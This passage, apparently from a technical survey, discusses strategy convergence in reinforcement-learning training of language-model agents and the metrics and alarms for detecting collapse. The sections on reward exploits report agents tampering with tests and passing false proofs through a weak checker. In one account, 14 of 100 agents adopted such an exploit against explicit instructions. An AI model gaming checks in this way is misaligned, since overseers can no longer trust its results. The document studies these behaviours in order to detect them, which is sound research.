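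One weakness of probing is that a detailed prompt can teach the model a strategy it would not otherwise have had. Huang and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they added suggested methods to their training problems. Detailed guidance led reasoning models to rely on the suggestion instead of reasoning for themselves. The researchers switched to a prompt that warns the model that the suggested method may be misleading and asks it to check whether the method applies. They also told the model that wrote the suggestions to leave out calculations and final answers, which would be a sensible rule for probes too.

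Even a clean result doesn't show that the agent will switch methods on its own, and in ordinary use nobody tells it to. An agent might run code competently on request and still keep searching when every search returns nothing.

### Whether many attempts still succeed

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability s, then for that problem

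pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

A model's average pass@64 across problems can fall while its average pass@1 rises. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems on 30 per cent of attempts before training. Its pass@1 is 30 per cent and its pass@64 is almost 100 per cent. After training, it solves five of the problems on 80 per cent of attempts and never solves the other five. Its pass@1 has risen to 40 per cent, but its pass@64 has fallen to 50 per cent. The model in Verma's comparison changed in the same way but by less, gaining two points on pass@1 and losing three on pass@64.

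Such a loss of variety is arguably harmless. A user who asks once is more likely to get a right answer, and a developer who wants the old variety can keep the old checkpoint. Making many attempts helps only if something, such as a set of software tests, can pick out the right one, and an agent that sends emails or places orders usually cannot try 64 times.

The argument is weaker if the developer plans to train the model further, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If a model solves a hard problem 2 per cent of the time, about 28 per cent of groups of 16 attempts will include a success, but at a success rate of 0.1 per cent, fewer than 2 per cent of groups will.

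Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give some indication of when trading diversity for accuracy stops being worthwhile. They found that the later stages of standard RLVR training added little to pass@1 but greatly reduced pass@k for large k. They attribute this to overtraining, in which updates continue on problems that can no longer improve the measure in question.

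If a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, for example, a group of 16 attempts includes a success 56 per cent of the time, so the problem often produces an update. But the model's pass@128 on that problem is already 99.9 per cent, so the update can barely improve it. The update can still make the successful approach more common and other approaches rarer, and because the same weights handle every problem, the model may lose rare successes on other problems.

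Yuan and colleagues also report that RLVR extends the range of problems a model can solve, but that overtraining hides this gain. On this account, the early part of a run may be useful specialisation and the later part harmful convergence. A developer who measured pass@k only at the end would see a net loss and might wrongly blame the whole run. Measuring it at several checkpoints would show when to stop training.

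Huang and colleagues found larger differences between training methods. With the 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2026, Mesh Learning's lead grew from 13.4 points in average accuracy to 32.6 points with 128 attempts per problem, or about ten of the 30 problems. The lead could have grown with more attempts because ordinary training removed whole approaches, or because Mesh Learning taught the model new ones. A developer could distinguish these explanations by comparing both trained models with the untrained one at 128 attempts.

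Pass@k counts solved problems, not methods, so a model can lose its second-best method on every problem without lowering its pass@k. Pass@k also depends on temperature. A very confident model repeats itself at the usual setting, and if its pass@k recovers at a higher temperature, the other strategies were rare but still present. On multiple-choice tests, a high pass@k means little, because random guessing among four options gives a pass@8 of 90 per cent.

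### An agent that stopped using its tool

The most direct test is to change the agent's situation, for instance by removing a tool or setting a new kind of task. Any agent tends to do worse with fewer resources, so the useful comparison is with an earlier checkpoint that faces the same change.

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, studied an agent that almost stopped using its only tool and improved anyway. They took Mini-o3, a vision model with 7 billion parameters that can zoom in on part of an image, and trained it with DAPO on 1,200 questions about the positions of objects in three-dimensional space, such as which of two things a person in a photograph is facing. They tested it mainly on 3DSRBench, which has 5,250 multiple-choice questions about spatial relationships, and averaged the score over eight attempts at each question.

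| Training | Share of attempts that used the tool | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% → 2% | 59.2% |
| Ordinary, tool banned | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for using the tool | 20% → 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy bonus | 20% → 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy bonus, tool banned | 0% | 57.8% |

Ordinary training and the entropy bonus had almost the same effect on tool use. The entropy of the choice between zooming and not zooming fell from 0.50 nats to 0.10 in one run and 0.13 in the other. Yet the run with the entropy bonus was 3.7 points more accurate, and the best of the five. An alarm on tool use would have gone off in both runs, and the final tool shares did not show which agent was better.

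The tool seems to have been useful during training, even though the trained agents rarely used it. The entropy bonus helped only when the tool was available, and when Kim and colleagues applied the bonus for just the first 60 steps, accuracy still reached 62.5 per cent. They compare the tool to scaffolding because zooming in early in training exposes the agent to more of each image, which teaches it to answer from the whole picture.

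Rewarding tool use directly did much less. The agent received a bonus when it used the tool and answered correctly. It soon zoomed in during every attempt, but its accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than with ordinary training. At step 40, it was zooming in about three times as often per question as the ordinary agent, but on much the same places. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average overlap between zoomed regions was about 0.56 with the tool bonus, 0.55 with ordinary training and 0.49 with the entropy bonus. The agent's reasoning before each zoom also became more repetitive. Frequent tool use was itself a form of convergence here, and a monitor that checked only whether the agent had stopped using tools would have missed it.

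Comparing 62.9 per cent with 59.2 per cent favours the entropy bonus, because 62.9 is the highest score that the run with the bonus reached at any point in training, while 59.2 is where ordinary training levelled off. The gap of 1.1 points between ordinary training and training without the tool is small enough to be due to chance.

The general pattern recurred in other experiments. Tool use again fell almost to zero with ordinary training on a different set of 6,000 questions. On questions about medical images, with another agent and a wider range of tools, the entropy bonus again gave the highest accuracy, at 48.8 per cent, compared with 47.2 per cent for the tool bonus and 46.3 per cent for ordinary training.

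Kim and colleagues also tested the agents on CV-Bench-3D, which has 1,200 questions about depth and distance. Mini-o3 scored 77.6 per cent before the new training. The score was 76.7 per cent after ordinary training, 74.5 with the tool bonus and 78.8 with the entropy bonus. With 1,200 questions, only the 3.1-point fall with the tool bonus is large enough to take seriously.

The choice of baseline matters more than any of these differences. The general-purpose model from which Mini-o3 was developed scores 82.9 per cent on the same test, according to a figure that Kim and colleagues take from another paper. If the two test set-ups are comparable, the earlier training in tool use had already lowered the model's score by about five points. A developer who used Mini-o3 as the baseline would not notice that drop.

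The agent trained with the entropy bonus used the tool in 3 per cent of its attempts, so taking the tool away would lower its score by about three points at most if it behaved the same way on the test. Tasks that require the tool are a greater risk. In visual search tests such as V*, the target is often tiny and zooming in can be essential. Kim and colleagues report no visual search results for their trained agents, so it is unclear whether the agents would start zooming in again. The fall in tool use is specialisation if they would, but if they would not, training has removed a skill that Mini-o3's developers specifically trained.

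### Why accuracy on GPQA did not have to collapse

On GPQA, a four-option science test, Huang and colleagues found that concentration can occur without collapse. This result could also be taken for specialisation. They attribute the exception to the overlap between answers, but the scores suggest a simpler reason to be cautious about that reading.

Both Qwen models in the experiment scored 13.7 per cent on GPQA before training, below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. GRPO raised the scores to 33.4 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 38.9 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter one. The models could have risen from 13.7 to 25 per cent just by learning to choose an option every time. The training reward encouraged this, since a wrong answer in the required format earned 0.1.

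Guessing also limits how far accuracy can fall. If the larger model lost all its scientific reasoning but still guessed among the options, its score would drop by only about eight points. On AIME, where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the same loss would take accuracy close to zero. The fact that GPQA accuracy didn't fall sharply is therefore weak evidence that the models kept the abilities they need. Asking the same questions without the options would be a better test, because it would remove both the overlap and most of the benefit of guessing.

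### Sorting the cases

When the tests disagree, the verdict depends on the agent's intended use. A fall in pass@64 matters much more for a coding model whose users can run tests on many candidate programs than for an assistant that answers once. In the table, a dash marks a question that the evidence above does not settle.

| Case | Reward or accuracy | Whether alternatives are recoverable | Performance under change | Verdict |
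|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual agent, entropy bonus | Rose to the best score of the five runs | – | About the same on a related test | Probably specialisation, unless it must do visual search |
| Visual agent, ordinary training | Rose | – | About the same on a related test | Specialisation on the main task, but weaker than it could have been |
| Visual agent, tool bonus | Rose slightly more than with ordinary training | – | Fell by 3.1 points on a related test | Probably harmful |
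| Research agent before rollback | Flat while entropy fell | Progress resumed from an earlier checkpoint | – | Probably harmful |
| Verma's model after reinforcement learning | First-attempt accuracy rose by two points | Pass@64 fell by three points | – | Depends on whether users can make many attempts |
| Late stages of standard RLVR training | Almost flat | Pass@k fell for large k | – | Harmful if many attempts or further training matter |
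| Models whose accuracy collapsed on mathematics | Rose, then dropped abruptly | Reportedly hard to recover by prompting | – | Harmful, though lost strategies may not be the only cause |
| Models trained for GPQA | Rose, with no necessary collapse | – | – | Undecided, because guessing hides losses |

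## Convergence on a strategy that exploits the reward

Rising reward usually suggests that an agent's convergence is useful, but it is misleading when the agent has found a reward exploit, a strategy that earns reward without achieving what the designers wanted the reward to measure. Most papers call this reward hacking. An agent that relies on an exploit can have high reward, low entropy and one dominant strategy, just like an agent that has learned to do its task well.

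Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem to compression. A reward reduces a complicated aim to a single score, so very different behaviours can earn the same score. For example, a flawed checker may give full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated one.

Indices of concentration cannot distinguish a legitimate strategy from one that exploits the reward, because they depend only on how common each strategy is. Suppose a coding agent used one strategy on 5 per cent of tasks and now uses it on 90 per cent. If the observer counts all other strategies as a second category, the divergence from the baseline is 2.4 nats, whether the agent's strategy is to repair the faulty code or to interfere with the tests. Testing the agent on new tasks helps only if something other than the original checker scores them, because an exploit that works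 in training will often work on new tasks too.

Someone has to read the agent's attempts to tell whether its strategy exploits the reward. This takes little effort when one strategy accounts for 90 per cent of attempts, because it will almost certainly appear in a random sample of two. If an exploit appears in only 2 per cent of attempts, the reader needs a sample of about 149 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Sorting the attempts by strategy first reduces the reading, since the reader can then take a few from each group.

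A judge model can help read the agent's attempts. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe work by Deshpande and others in which a judge compared a group of attempts, some honest and some possibly not. It detected subtle exploits that judges missed when they read each attempt alone. If an exploit has already taken over, a group of recent attempts may contain nothing else, so the operator should add some from before it took over.

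### How an exploit can spread without an alarm

Developers often track the KL divergence between the model in training and the model they started with. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that this measure adds up changes in token probabilities without regard to their meaning. The model can adopt a flattering tone, for instance, while barely changing the total. They also note that severe over-optimisation of reward models occurs even under strict limits on divergence.

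A model can converge on an exploit while diverging little from the model it started as. If it already uses the exploit in a fraction q of its responses, the minimum divergence needed to use it every time is −ln q, however long the responses are. For an exploit that starts at 1 per cent, this is 4.6 nats. With a drift penalty coefficient of β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.046, so training favours the exploit if it raises average reward by more than 0.046.

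Suppose a model has one honest strategy and one exploit, writes 1,000 tokens per response, and doesn't change how it words each strategy. As the exploit spreads, the measures, in nats, change as follows.

| Responses that use the exploit | Entropy of strategies | Divergence per response | Divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.0006 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0.0016 |
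| 75% | 0.56 | 2.89 | 0.0029 |
| 99% | 0.06 | 4.50 | 0.0045 |

Entropy rises at first, because the exploit adds a second strategy, and then returns to its starting value, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show no change in entropy. The divergence per response is large, but counting strategies reveals the change only if the categories separate the exploit from honest work. The change is also easy to miss on a chart of token probabilities. If ordinary learning had already moved the model by 0.05 nats per token, the complete takeover would add only about 9 per cent to that.

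By contrast, the narrowing is obvious in a model that starts with more variety. If the model uses four honest methods equally often and an exploit then accounts for 97 per cent of its responses, the effective number of strategies falls from 4 to 1.2. But a developer who sees reward rising at the same time may mistake the narrowing for mastery.

Where an exploit is visible also depends on the kind of exploit. Padding an answer or flattering the user changes the wording but not the tool calls. Fabricated reasoning may leave even the final answer unchanged. Tampering with tests or logs does change the agent's actions, but a tool log will show this only if it records which files the agent edited.

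Some detectors use the content of responses instead of their frequency. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe one called the Cluster Separation Index, by Miao and others. It relies on a reward model trained to discard information that does not help predict people's preferences. Ordinary responses form compact clusters in the reward model's internal representation, and the index flags responses far outside them. It can therefore detect an exploit that barely affects divergence.

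The index requires access to a reward model's internal states, so it can't be used with the checking programs in RLVR, which have none. It could also miss an exploit that the reward model represents in the same way as good work. A new and legitimate method might be an outlier, so a person still has to read what the index flags. The survey calls extreme outliers early indicators of hacking, but its account of the index gives no false-alarm rate.

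Miao and others also track the size of the policy's final-layer activations, which they found drops sharply as reward hacking occurs. The survey links this drop to a loss of mutual information between the response and the user's input. The measure is therefore better suited to detecting exploits that apply one template to every request than exploits that the policy adapts to each task.

### Reward failures in a search agent

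Verma mentions a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so the reward alone would have looked like steady progress. When this happens, Verma recommends examining each component of the reward separately and auditing the agent's behaviour.

The search agent from earlier sections had a reward with five components. Verma reports that a linear version of this reward, which adds the components together, led to hacking and collapse. As an invented example, suppose a correct answer earns 1 and good habits, such as a tidy format, earn up to 0.8 more. The agent could then earn 0.8 for a wrong answer.

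| Strategy | Correct answers | Average bonus | Sum | Bonus only when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works on the question | 40% | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Performs every rewarded habit | 10% | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

Under the plain sum, training favours the strategy that is correct only a quarter as often as the other. Giving the bonus only for correct answers makes training favour the more accurate strategy. Verma's remedy also ties the reward to correctness, using a smooth gate.

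Verma found that training collapsed when the bonuses were removed altogether and the reward was F1 alone, a score for the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. Training with several reward components did not collapse. The needless, near-duplicate searches described earlier also appeared when the agent had no rewards for behaviour. Those searches earned nothing, so they were waste and not strictly an exploit. An agent rewarded for each search could produce an identical log, and its searches would be an exploit, so an observer needs to know the reward as well as the behaviour to tell the two apart.

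### Onset across training seeds

Whether an exploit takes over can depend on chance. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems in an environment where it could interfere with its own tests. They counted a model as hacking when responses that used an exploit outnumbered correct ones, or when its success rate fell below half that of the untrained model.

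This definition does not require a dominant strategy. Each training step used 256 attempts. If 30 exploited the loophole, 20 were correct and the rest failed in various ways, the model would count as hacking even though exploits made up only 12 per cent of attempts. With 120 exploits and 130 correct answers, it would not count as hacking, even though exploits made up 47 per cent. An alarm based on concentration could therefore go off at quite a different time from one based on this definition.

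Wong and colleagues ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data. On hard problems, which the untrained model solved 20 per cent of the time, all ten unmonitored runs ended in hacking. On easier problems, which it solved 49 per cent of the time, six of the ten did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, which suggests that the other four had mostly avoided the exploit rather than postponed it.

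With only ten runs in each group, the difference between six of ten runs and all ten could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). The evidence for the delay is stronger (p < 0.001), and runs with monitors showed the same trends.

One possible explanation for the effect of difficulty is how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 uses an exploit and earns a reward of 1. The exploit's advantage is 3.9 if the other 15 attempts fail, but only 0.9 if eight of them succeed honestly, so the update reinforces the exploit much less in the second case.

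Variation between seeds is also to be expected if the model has to find the exploit by chance. At a rate of one in 10,000 attempts, the first use would come after about 40 steps on average, with a 10 per cent chance of it coming by step 4 and a 10 per cent chance of it taking more than 90 steps. A single clean run is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe. If 60 per cent of runs end in hacking, a developer who trains once has a 40 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who trains three times still has a 6 per cent chance.

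### An exploit that spread among 100 agents

An exploit can also spread between agents with no further training. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Their instructions forbade cheating. After the agents had solved 37 problems honestly, one found a weakness in the checking software that let a submission pass without proving the intended statement. The group then used this exploit to get submissions for the other 34 problems accepted in about 27 minutes.

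The platform put every accepted submission into a shared library. Agents studied the false proofs there and copied the method into their notes, and some passed it on in direct messages. Each problem also closed as soon as the checker accepted a submission, so an honest agent could lose the problem to one that cheated. By Kumari's final count, 9 per cent of agents were exploiters, 5 per cent adopted the exploit after first following the rules, 24 per cent were whistleblowers and 62 per cent never noticed the exploit.

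How much convergence an observer would have seen depends on what they count as a separate strategy. The figures below use two categories, honest work and the exploit.

| What the observer counts | Exploit's share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs before the discovery | 0 of 37 | 0 nats |
| Accepted proofs after it | 34 of 34 | 0 nats |
| Accepted proofs in the whole run | 34 of 71 | 0.69 nats |
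| Agents at the end | 14 of 100 | 0.40 nats |

The pooled proofs switched completely from one category to the other, but their entropy was zero both before and after the switch. Entropy over the whole run was close to the maximum for two categories. Counting agents instead of proofs would have shown variety rising, as the share of agents using the exploit went from zero to 14 per cent. Dividing the honest proofs by technique would probably have shown variety falling, since the same exploit solved 34 different problems.

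Separate counts for each agent would have shown which agents changed and in what order, which is the best evidence of spread. These counts would have been noisy, because the 14 agents that used the exploit had only 34 accepted submissions between them, or about 2.4 each. An observer would also have needed their failed attempts and messages. An average across all 100 agents would have hidden most of the change, because 86 of them never adopted the exploit.

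The group's speed would have been a simpler clue. According to the clock times in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the first 37 solutions took 57 minutes, or 0.65 a minute. The rate then roughly doubled on the problems that nobody had yet solved. A real breakthrough could also have caused that jump, so it would only have been a reason to read the new proofs.

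*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) proposes analysing the first appearance of a prohibited strategy, its adoption by other agents and their recovery from it as separate processes. It hypothesises that agents seldom start a harmful shortcut but readily follow one presented as another agent's established plan. The DeepMind figures support this only in part. Besides the discoverer, about 37 agents noticed the exploit, and 13 of them (35 per cent) used it. This rate is much higher than the 14 per cent among all agents, but most of those that noticed the exploit still refused to use it.

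These shares come from one run in which the agents influenced one another through the library, so the data are not 100 independent observations. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in other runs, which makes the result less likely to be a fluke but does not show how much the shares vary from run to run.

The whistleblowers found the exploit by reading proofs. One examined the library after losing a difficult problem to another agent, worked out what had happened, warned others and filed bug reports. Another confirmed the weakness with its own test and reported it without exploiting it. They sent their complaints to a feedback channel that the researchers read only after the run.

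## How early and how reliable the warnings are

A useful warning has to arrive while someone can still act on it, and it has to be right often enough that people keep responding to it. The usual evidence for an early warning is a chart in which some measure changes before accuracy falls. This is weak evidence, because a developer who tracks twenty measures will nearly always find one that changed first.

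To test an alarm properly, a researcher fixes the measure, the threshold and the definition of failure in advance, then applies them to runs that were not used to choose them. The hit rate is the share of failing runs in which the alarm goes off before the failure, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs in which it goes off. The lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the failure.

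### Why half the alarms can be wrong

Suppose 20 of a developer's 100 training runs will fail, and a monitor has an 80 per cent hit rate and a 20 per cent false-alarm rate.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail | 16 | 4 |
| Runs that stay healthy | 16 | 64 |

Only half of the 32 alarms are right. The false-alarm rate is much lower than the hit rate, but four times as many runs succeed as fail. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only 4 of the 68 runs without one fail, or about 6 per cent.

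A smaller share of the same monitor's alarms are correct when failures are rarer. If 5 runs in 100 fail, it produces 4 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so about 17 per cent are correct. If 60 in 100 fail, as in the experiments on reward exploits with easier problems, about 86 per cent are correct. Researchers who study collapse often choose settings that cause it, so alarms will tend to look more reliable in their experiments than in ordinary training.

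Whether a developer can tolerate false alarms depends on what they do in response. Saving an extra checkpoint and reading a few attempts takes little effort. But raising the entropy bonus after a false alarm could damage a healthy run because, as Tai and colleagues point out, extra pressure to explore early in training can stop an agent from building on successes it has just found.

### The Mirrored Entanglement Index

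Huang and colleagues propose an alarm based on their idea that attempts with the same strategy respond alike to updates. For each attempt in a group, the software computes a vector v, the gradient of the attempt's log-probability with respect to the logits. (Logits are the raw scores that the network converts into token probabilities.) The vector gives the direction in which to push the scores to make that attempt more likely. For a group of G attempts, the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI) is

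MEI = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_G|² ÷ (|v₁|² + |v₂|² + … + |v_G|²)

If the vectors are unrelated, the numerator and denominator are about equal, so the index is about 1. If the vectors are identical, the index equals G, which was 16 in these experiments. The gradients with respect to the network's weights would be a more direct measure, but storing them for every attempt takes too much memory, whereas the logits are already available.

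Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 1.013, using a three-standard-deviation rule on measurements from two Qwen models on three datasets before any reinforcement learning. A strength of this method is that the threshold did not depend on which runs later collapsed. The threshold is also extremely sensitive. If the 16 vectors have equal lengths, an index of 1.013 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.0009 between pairs, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction.

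As a simple example, suppose a policy uses strategy A with probability p and strategy B otherwise, and never varies its wording. Making A more likely makes B less likely, so the two strategies' vectors point in opposite directions. The vectors must also average to zero over the policy's own attempts, so an attempt with A has a vector of length 1 − p and an attempt with B has one of length p. Averaged over many groups of 16, the index takes the following values.

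| Share of attempts that use A | Average MEI |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 1.02 |
| 75% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 3.4 |
| 99% | 13.7 |

The average passes the threshold before A's share of attempts reaches 60 per cent, while the policy still uses both strategies regularly. It then rises steeply as A becomes dominant. When A's share is 99 per cent, about 85 per cent of groups contain only A and have an index of 16, while most of the others contain a single attempt with B and have an index of about 0.7.

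The average depends on how the developer combines groups. If the developer sums the numerators over many groups and divides by the sum of the denominators, the result is 1 for every split in the table, because both sums average 16p(1 − p) per group. A developer who pooled the data this way would never see an alarm.

Real attempts that use the same strategy also differ in wording, which adds an unrelated part to each vector. If wording contributes as much to the vectors as strategy does when attempts are evenly split between strategies, the average index is about 1.00 instead of 13.7 once 99 per cent of attempts use the same one, and the alarm does not go off. By then, the common strategy's own vector is so short that the wording outweighs it. The index therefore probably rises sharply only if attempts become alike in wording as well as method, so it could miss an agent that settles on one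 method but keeps describing it in different ways.

Huang and colleagues' proof leaves this possibility open. It shows that if the logit gradients converge, the gradients with respect to the weights converge too. To guarantee that the index rises whenever one strategy takes over, they would need to prove the reverse. So a high index is better evidence of convergence than a low index is of variety.

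### What an early crossing says about the time of failure

In the GRPO run that Huang and colleagues use to illustrate the alarm, the index crosses 1.013 early in training. It surges much later, and then accuracy collapses. The early crossing gives the developer a long lead time but does not indicate when the collapse will happen.

Suppose the index crosses the threshold at step 50 in two runs, and one run collapses at step 300 and the other at step 900. The lead times of 250 and 850 steps are long, but a developer at step 50 can't tell which run will collapse first. A timer that went off at step 50 in every run would have the same hit rate and lead times. The index is more useful than the timer only if it stays below the threshold in runs that remain healthy, or crosses it earlier in runs that collapse sooner.

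The index stayed low in runs with Mesh Learning, the strategy-balancing method, and those runs kept their accuracy. But Mesh Learning changes the updates that the index measures, so a low value could be an effect of the method rather than a sign that the run will stay healthy. Ordinary GRPO runs that do not collapse, which Huang and colleagues expect to occur occasionally, would be a more informative comparison. They report that the index rose above the threshold before collapse across several models, algorithms and penalties, but they give no false-alarm rate. Their GPQA exception, where concentration did not necessarily lead to collapse, suggests that the rate is not zero.

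Repeated checking would add false alarms. A normally distributed reading is more than three standard deviations above its mean by chance about 0.13 per cent of the time. If a monitor takes an independent reading at each of 500 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 49 per cent. Requiring several high readings in a row would remove most of these false alarms.

The late surge may be a better guide to timing than the first crossing. It would need its own threshold, set on some runs and tested on others.

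### Turn counts in a failing search agent

Verma reports a shorter warning from the search agent described in earlier sections. In four unsuccessful runs (G1 to G4), the training software normalised each reward component separately before combining them. About 15 steps before the reward fell, the number of search-and-read turns per attempt jumped. Verma therefore suggests an alarm when the average number of turns exceeds 1.5 times its baseline, so an agent that normally takes four turns would trigger it above six.

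During what Verma calls "strategy collapse", the agent took erratic numbers of turns rather than settling on one strategy. The signal may therefore warn of failure, but it does not detect convergence. An agent that converged on a fixed routine would normally have more uniform turn counts, and if that routine was a single search per question, the alarm would never go off.

Reward is said to change last because it is an outcome, but this only partly explains why the turn count changes earlier. The software computes both from the same attempts, so behaviour can change well before the reward only if the change has little effect on the reward at first. Needless searches might have little effect at first, whereas breaking the format of a tool call would probably lower the reward at once.

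Four runs are also thin evidence, and three of these had problems. One was unstable and crashed, another ran out of memory at about step 213, and a third had learned nothing by about step 250. A run that never learns has no obvious point where its reward collapses, so it is hard to see how every run could have given 15 steps of warning. The threshold comes from the same runs, and Verma presents it as a rule of thumb to adjust for each agent. Without turn counts from healthy runs, the false-alarm rate can't be estimated. A healthy agent could easily set off the alarm if its developer raised the turn limit or gave it harder questions.

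*LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a system for training coding agents and reports a collapse with the opposite pattern. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on 449 tasks, and its training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 over 29 logged steps. Its score on held-out tasks fell from 0.230 to 0.014. Between steps 17 and 25, the average number of turns dropped from 9 to 1. In a typical late attempt, the agent wrote its shell commands as text in its answer instead of calling the tool that would have run them.

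This agent converged on one course of action, and Verma's alarm would have missed it because the number of turns fell instead of rising. An alarm on falling token entropy would have missed it too, since entropy rose from 0.134 to 0.230. A developer who monitors turn counts should therefore set a lower limit as well as an upper one. Even a lower limit might not have given much warning here, because turns and reward fell over the same steps.

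Verma's catalogue of other failures lists the range of steps in which each tends to appear, such as 50 to 150 for repetitive text that exploits the reward and 100 to 300 for excessive drift from the reference model. These ranges are useful for deciding when to look closely, but they don't show how long before a failure appears an alarm would go off.

### A rule tested on new runs

The test in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to meeting the requirements. Its agents carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, with up to 50 actions per attempt. Besides the reward for completing a task, they earned a small reward linked to how accurately they predicted what they would observe next.

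An agent can make its observations easy to predict by staying in one place. When every attempt in a group failed at the task, the prediction reward was the main difference between them, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnified that difference. Agents then learned to be predictable and failed more often, which gave the prediction reward still more influence. Wang compared a collapsed agent with a healthy one over 12 attempts each. The collapsed agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per attempt, against 4.6 for the healthy one, and 93 per cent of its actions repeated the previous action, against 21 per cent. It also made far fewer invalid moves (0.5 per cent against 17.3 per cent), so a check for valid commands would have scored the collapsed agent higher.

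Wang's alarm goes off once a run has met all three of these conditions, which need not happen at the same time:

- Token entropy has declined.
- Prediction accuracy has reached at least 95 per cent.
- The average attempt has lasted at least 95 per cent of the maximum number of actions.

Entropy alone gave false alarms in three healthy or partly healthy runs. It fell to 0.095 in a run that was succeeding, to 0.094 in one whose prediction accuracy was falling, and to 0.04 in another just before the success rate jumped from 28 to 59 per cent. After collapse, entropy rebounded to between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the size of the model, although the agents still solved nothing. A developer who looked only at current entropy could therefore have stopped a run that was about to improve and continued one that had already collapsed.

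Verma's runs show a similar problem. In one, entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated with no clear trend. In another, the length of the agent's responses later collapsed despite entropy controls and good early results.

Requiring several conditions to be met reduces false alarms but misses more failures. Suppose two independent alarms each go off in 80 per cent of failing runs and 20 per cent of healthy ones, as in the earlier example. Both go off in 64 per cent of failing runs and 4 per cent of healthy ones. With 20 failures in 100 runs, requiring both gives about 13 correct alarms and three false ones. About 80 per cent of alarms are then correct, compared with half for a single alarm, but about seven failures go undetected instead of four. Real signals from the same run are unlikely to be independent, so the gain would usually be smaller.

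Wang chose the thresholds using four collapsed runs, froze the rule, and applied it once to 14 others. The rule detected all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps before they happened. It also raised an alarm in one of the 11 runs that had seemed healthy. That run later scored 38.6 per cent in a larger evaluation, compared with 42.9 per cent for its matching baseline, so it may have been slightly worse than it looked, but it never collapsed, so it is fairer to count the alarm as false.

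This is a much better test than a chart of one run, but the samples are small. The rule caught all three failing runs, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 29 to 100 per cent for the hit rate. It raised a false alarm in one of 11 healthy runs, which gives an interval of almost zero to 41 per cent for the false-alarm rate. If 20 runs in 100 fail, about 73 per cent of alarms would be right at the observed rates, but only about 15 per cent at the pessimistic ends of both intervals. Wang acknowledges that two of the healthy runs also helped to inspire the rule, so only nine of them are fully independent.

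Five more runs collapsed after the evaluation, including two in WebShop, a simulated shopping site, but Wang never scored them against the rule. Scoring them would narrow the interval for the hit rate without requiring new runs, and the WebShop runs would test whether the rule works outside ALFWorld.

### When it is too late to act

Lead time depends on the definition of failure. Wang measured it to the first evaluation in a lasting period of at most 6.5 per cent success. In the original run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate began to decline at about step 45 and first reached zero at step 85. Measuring to the zero instead of the start of the decline would give the same alarm about 40 more steps of lead time. An alarm 13 steps before the collapse may well have come after the decline had begun.

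Early warning matters because Wang found no way to recover a collapsed agent. Gradually removing the prediction reward prevented collapse only when the removal finished early, while the agent was still improving. That run had a success rate of 40.1 per cent, whereas a run with a slower schedule collapsed. Switching off the division by the standard deviation prevents collapse when it is done from the start of a run. When Wang did it 70 steps after the first zero, the agent scored zero in all 11 evaluations that followed.

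In these experiments, 150 steps took 18 to 24 hours. An alarm 73 steps ahead therefore left about 9 to 12 hours to respond, and one 13 steps ahead left about two, which is not much if it goes off overnight. Wang scheduled the interventions in advance, so the experiments do not test whether responding to the alarm would have saved a run.

Verma recommends saving a checkpoint as soon as an alarm goes off. If behaviour deteriorates before the reward does, the model saved in that checkpoint may already be damaged. The developer should therefore also keep earlier checkpoints, going back at least as far as the longest expected delay between the first change in behaviour and the alarm.

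Stopping a run too soon can also be a mistake. In separate experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, Wang trained the model directly to write correct predictions instead of rewarding it for them. The three runs differed only in their random seed, and two fell to zero success within the first 30 steps. One of these stayed at zero for the remaining 130 steps. The other recovered after three evaluations at zero and solved 85 per cent of tasks in the final test, one of the highest scores in the study. The third run reached 71.9 per cent and then collapsed at about step 85.

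The three-part rule does not cover these collapses, because the attempts did not reach the maximum length. In the run that never recovered, the signs were a fall in entropy from 0.45 to 0.03 and responses that shrank from 179 to 36 tokens per action. Wang treats such cases as outside the rule's scope, which is reasonable for a test of one mechanism. A developer who wants to detect any collapse would count both as misses, making the hit rate three out of five.

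### Comparing the signals

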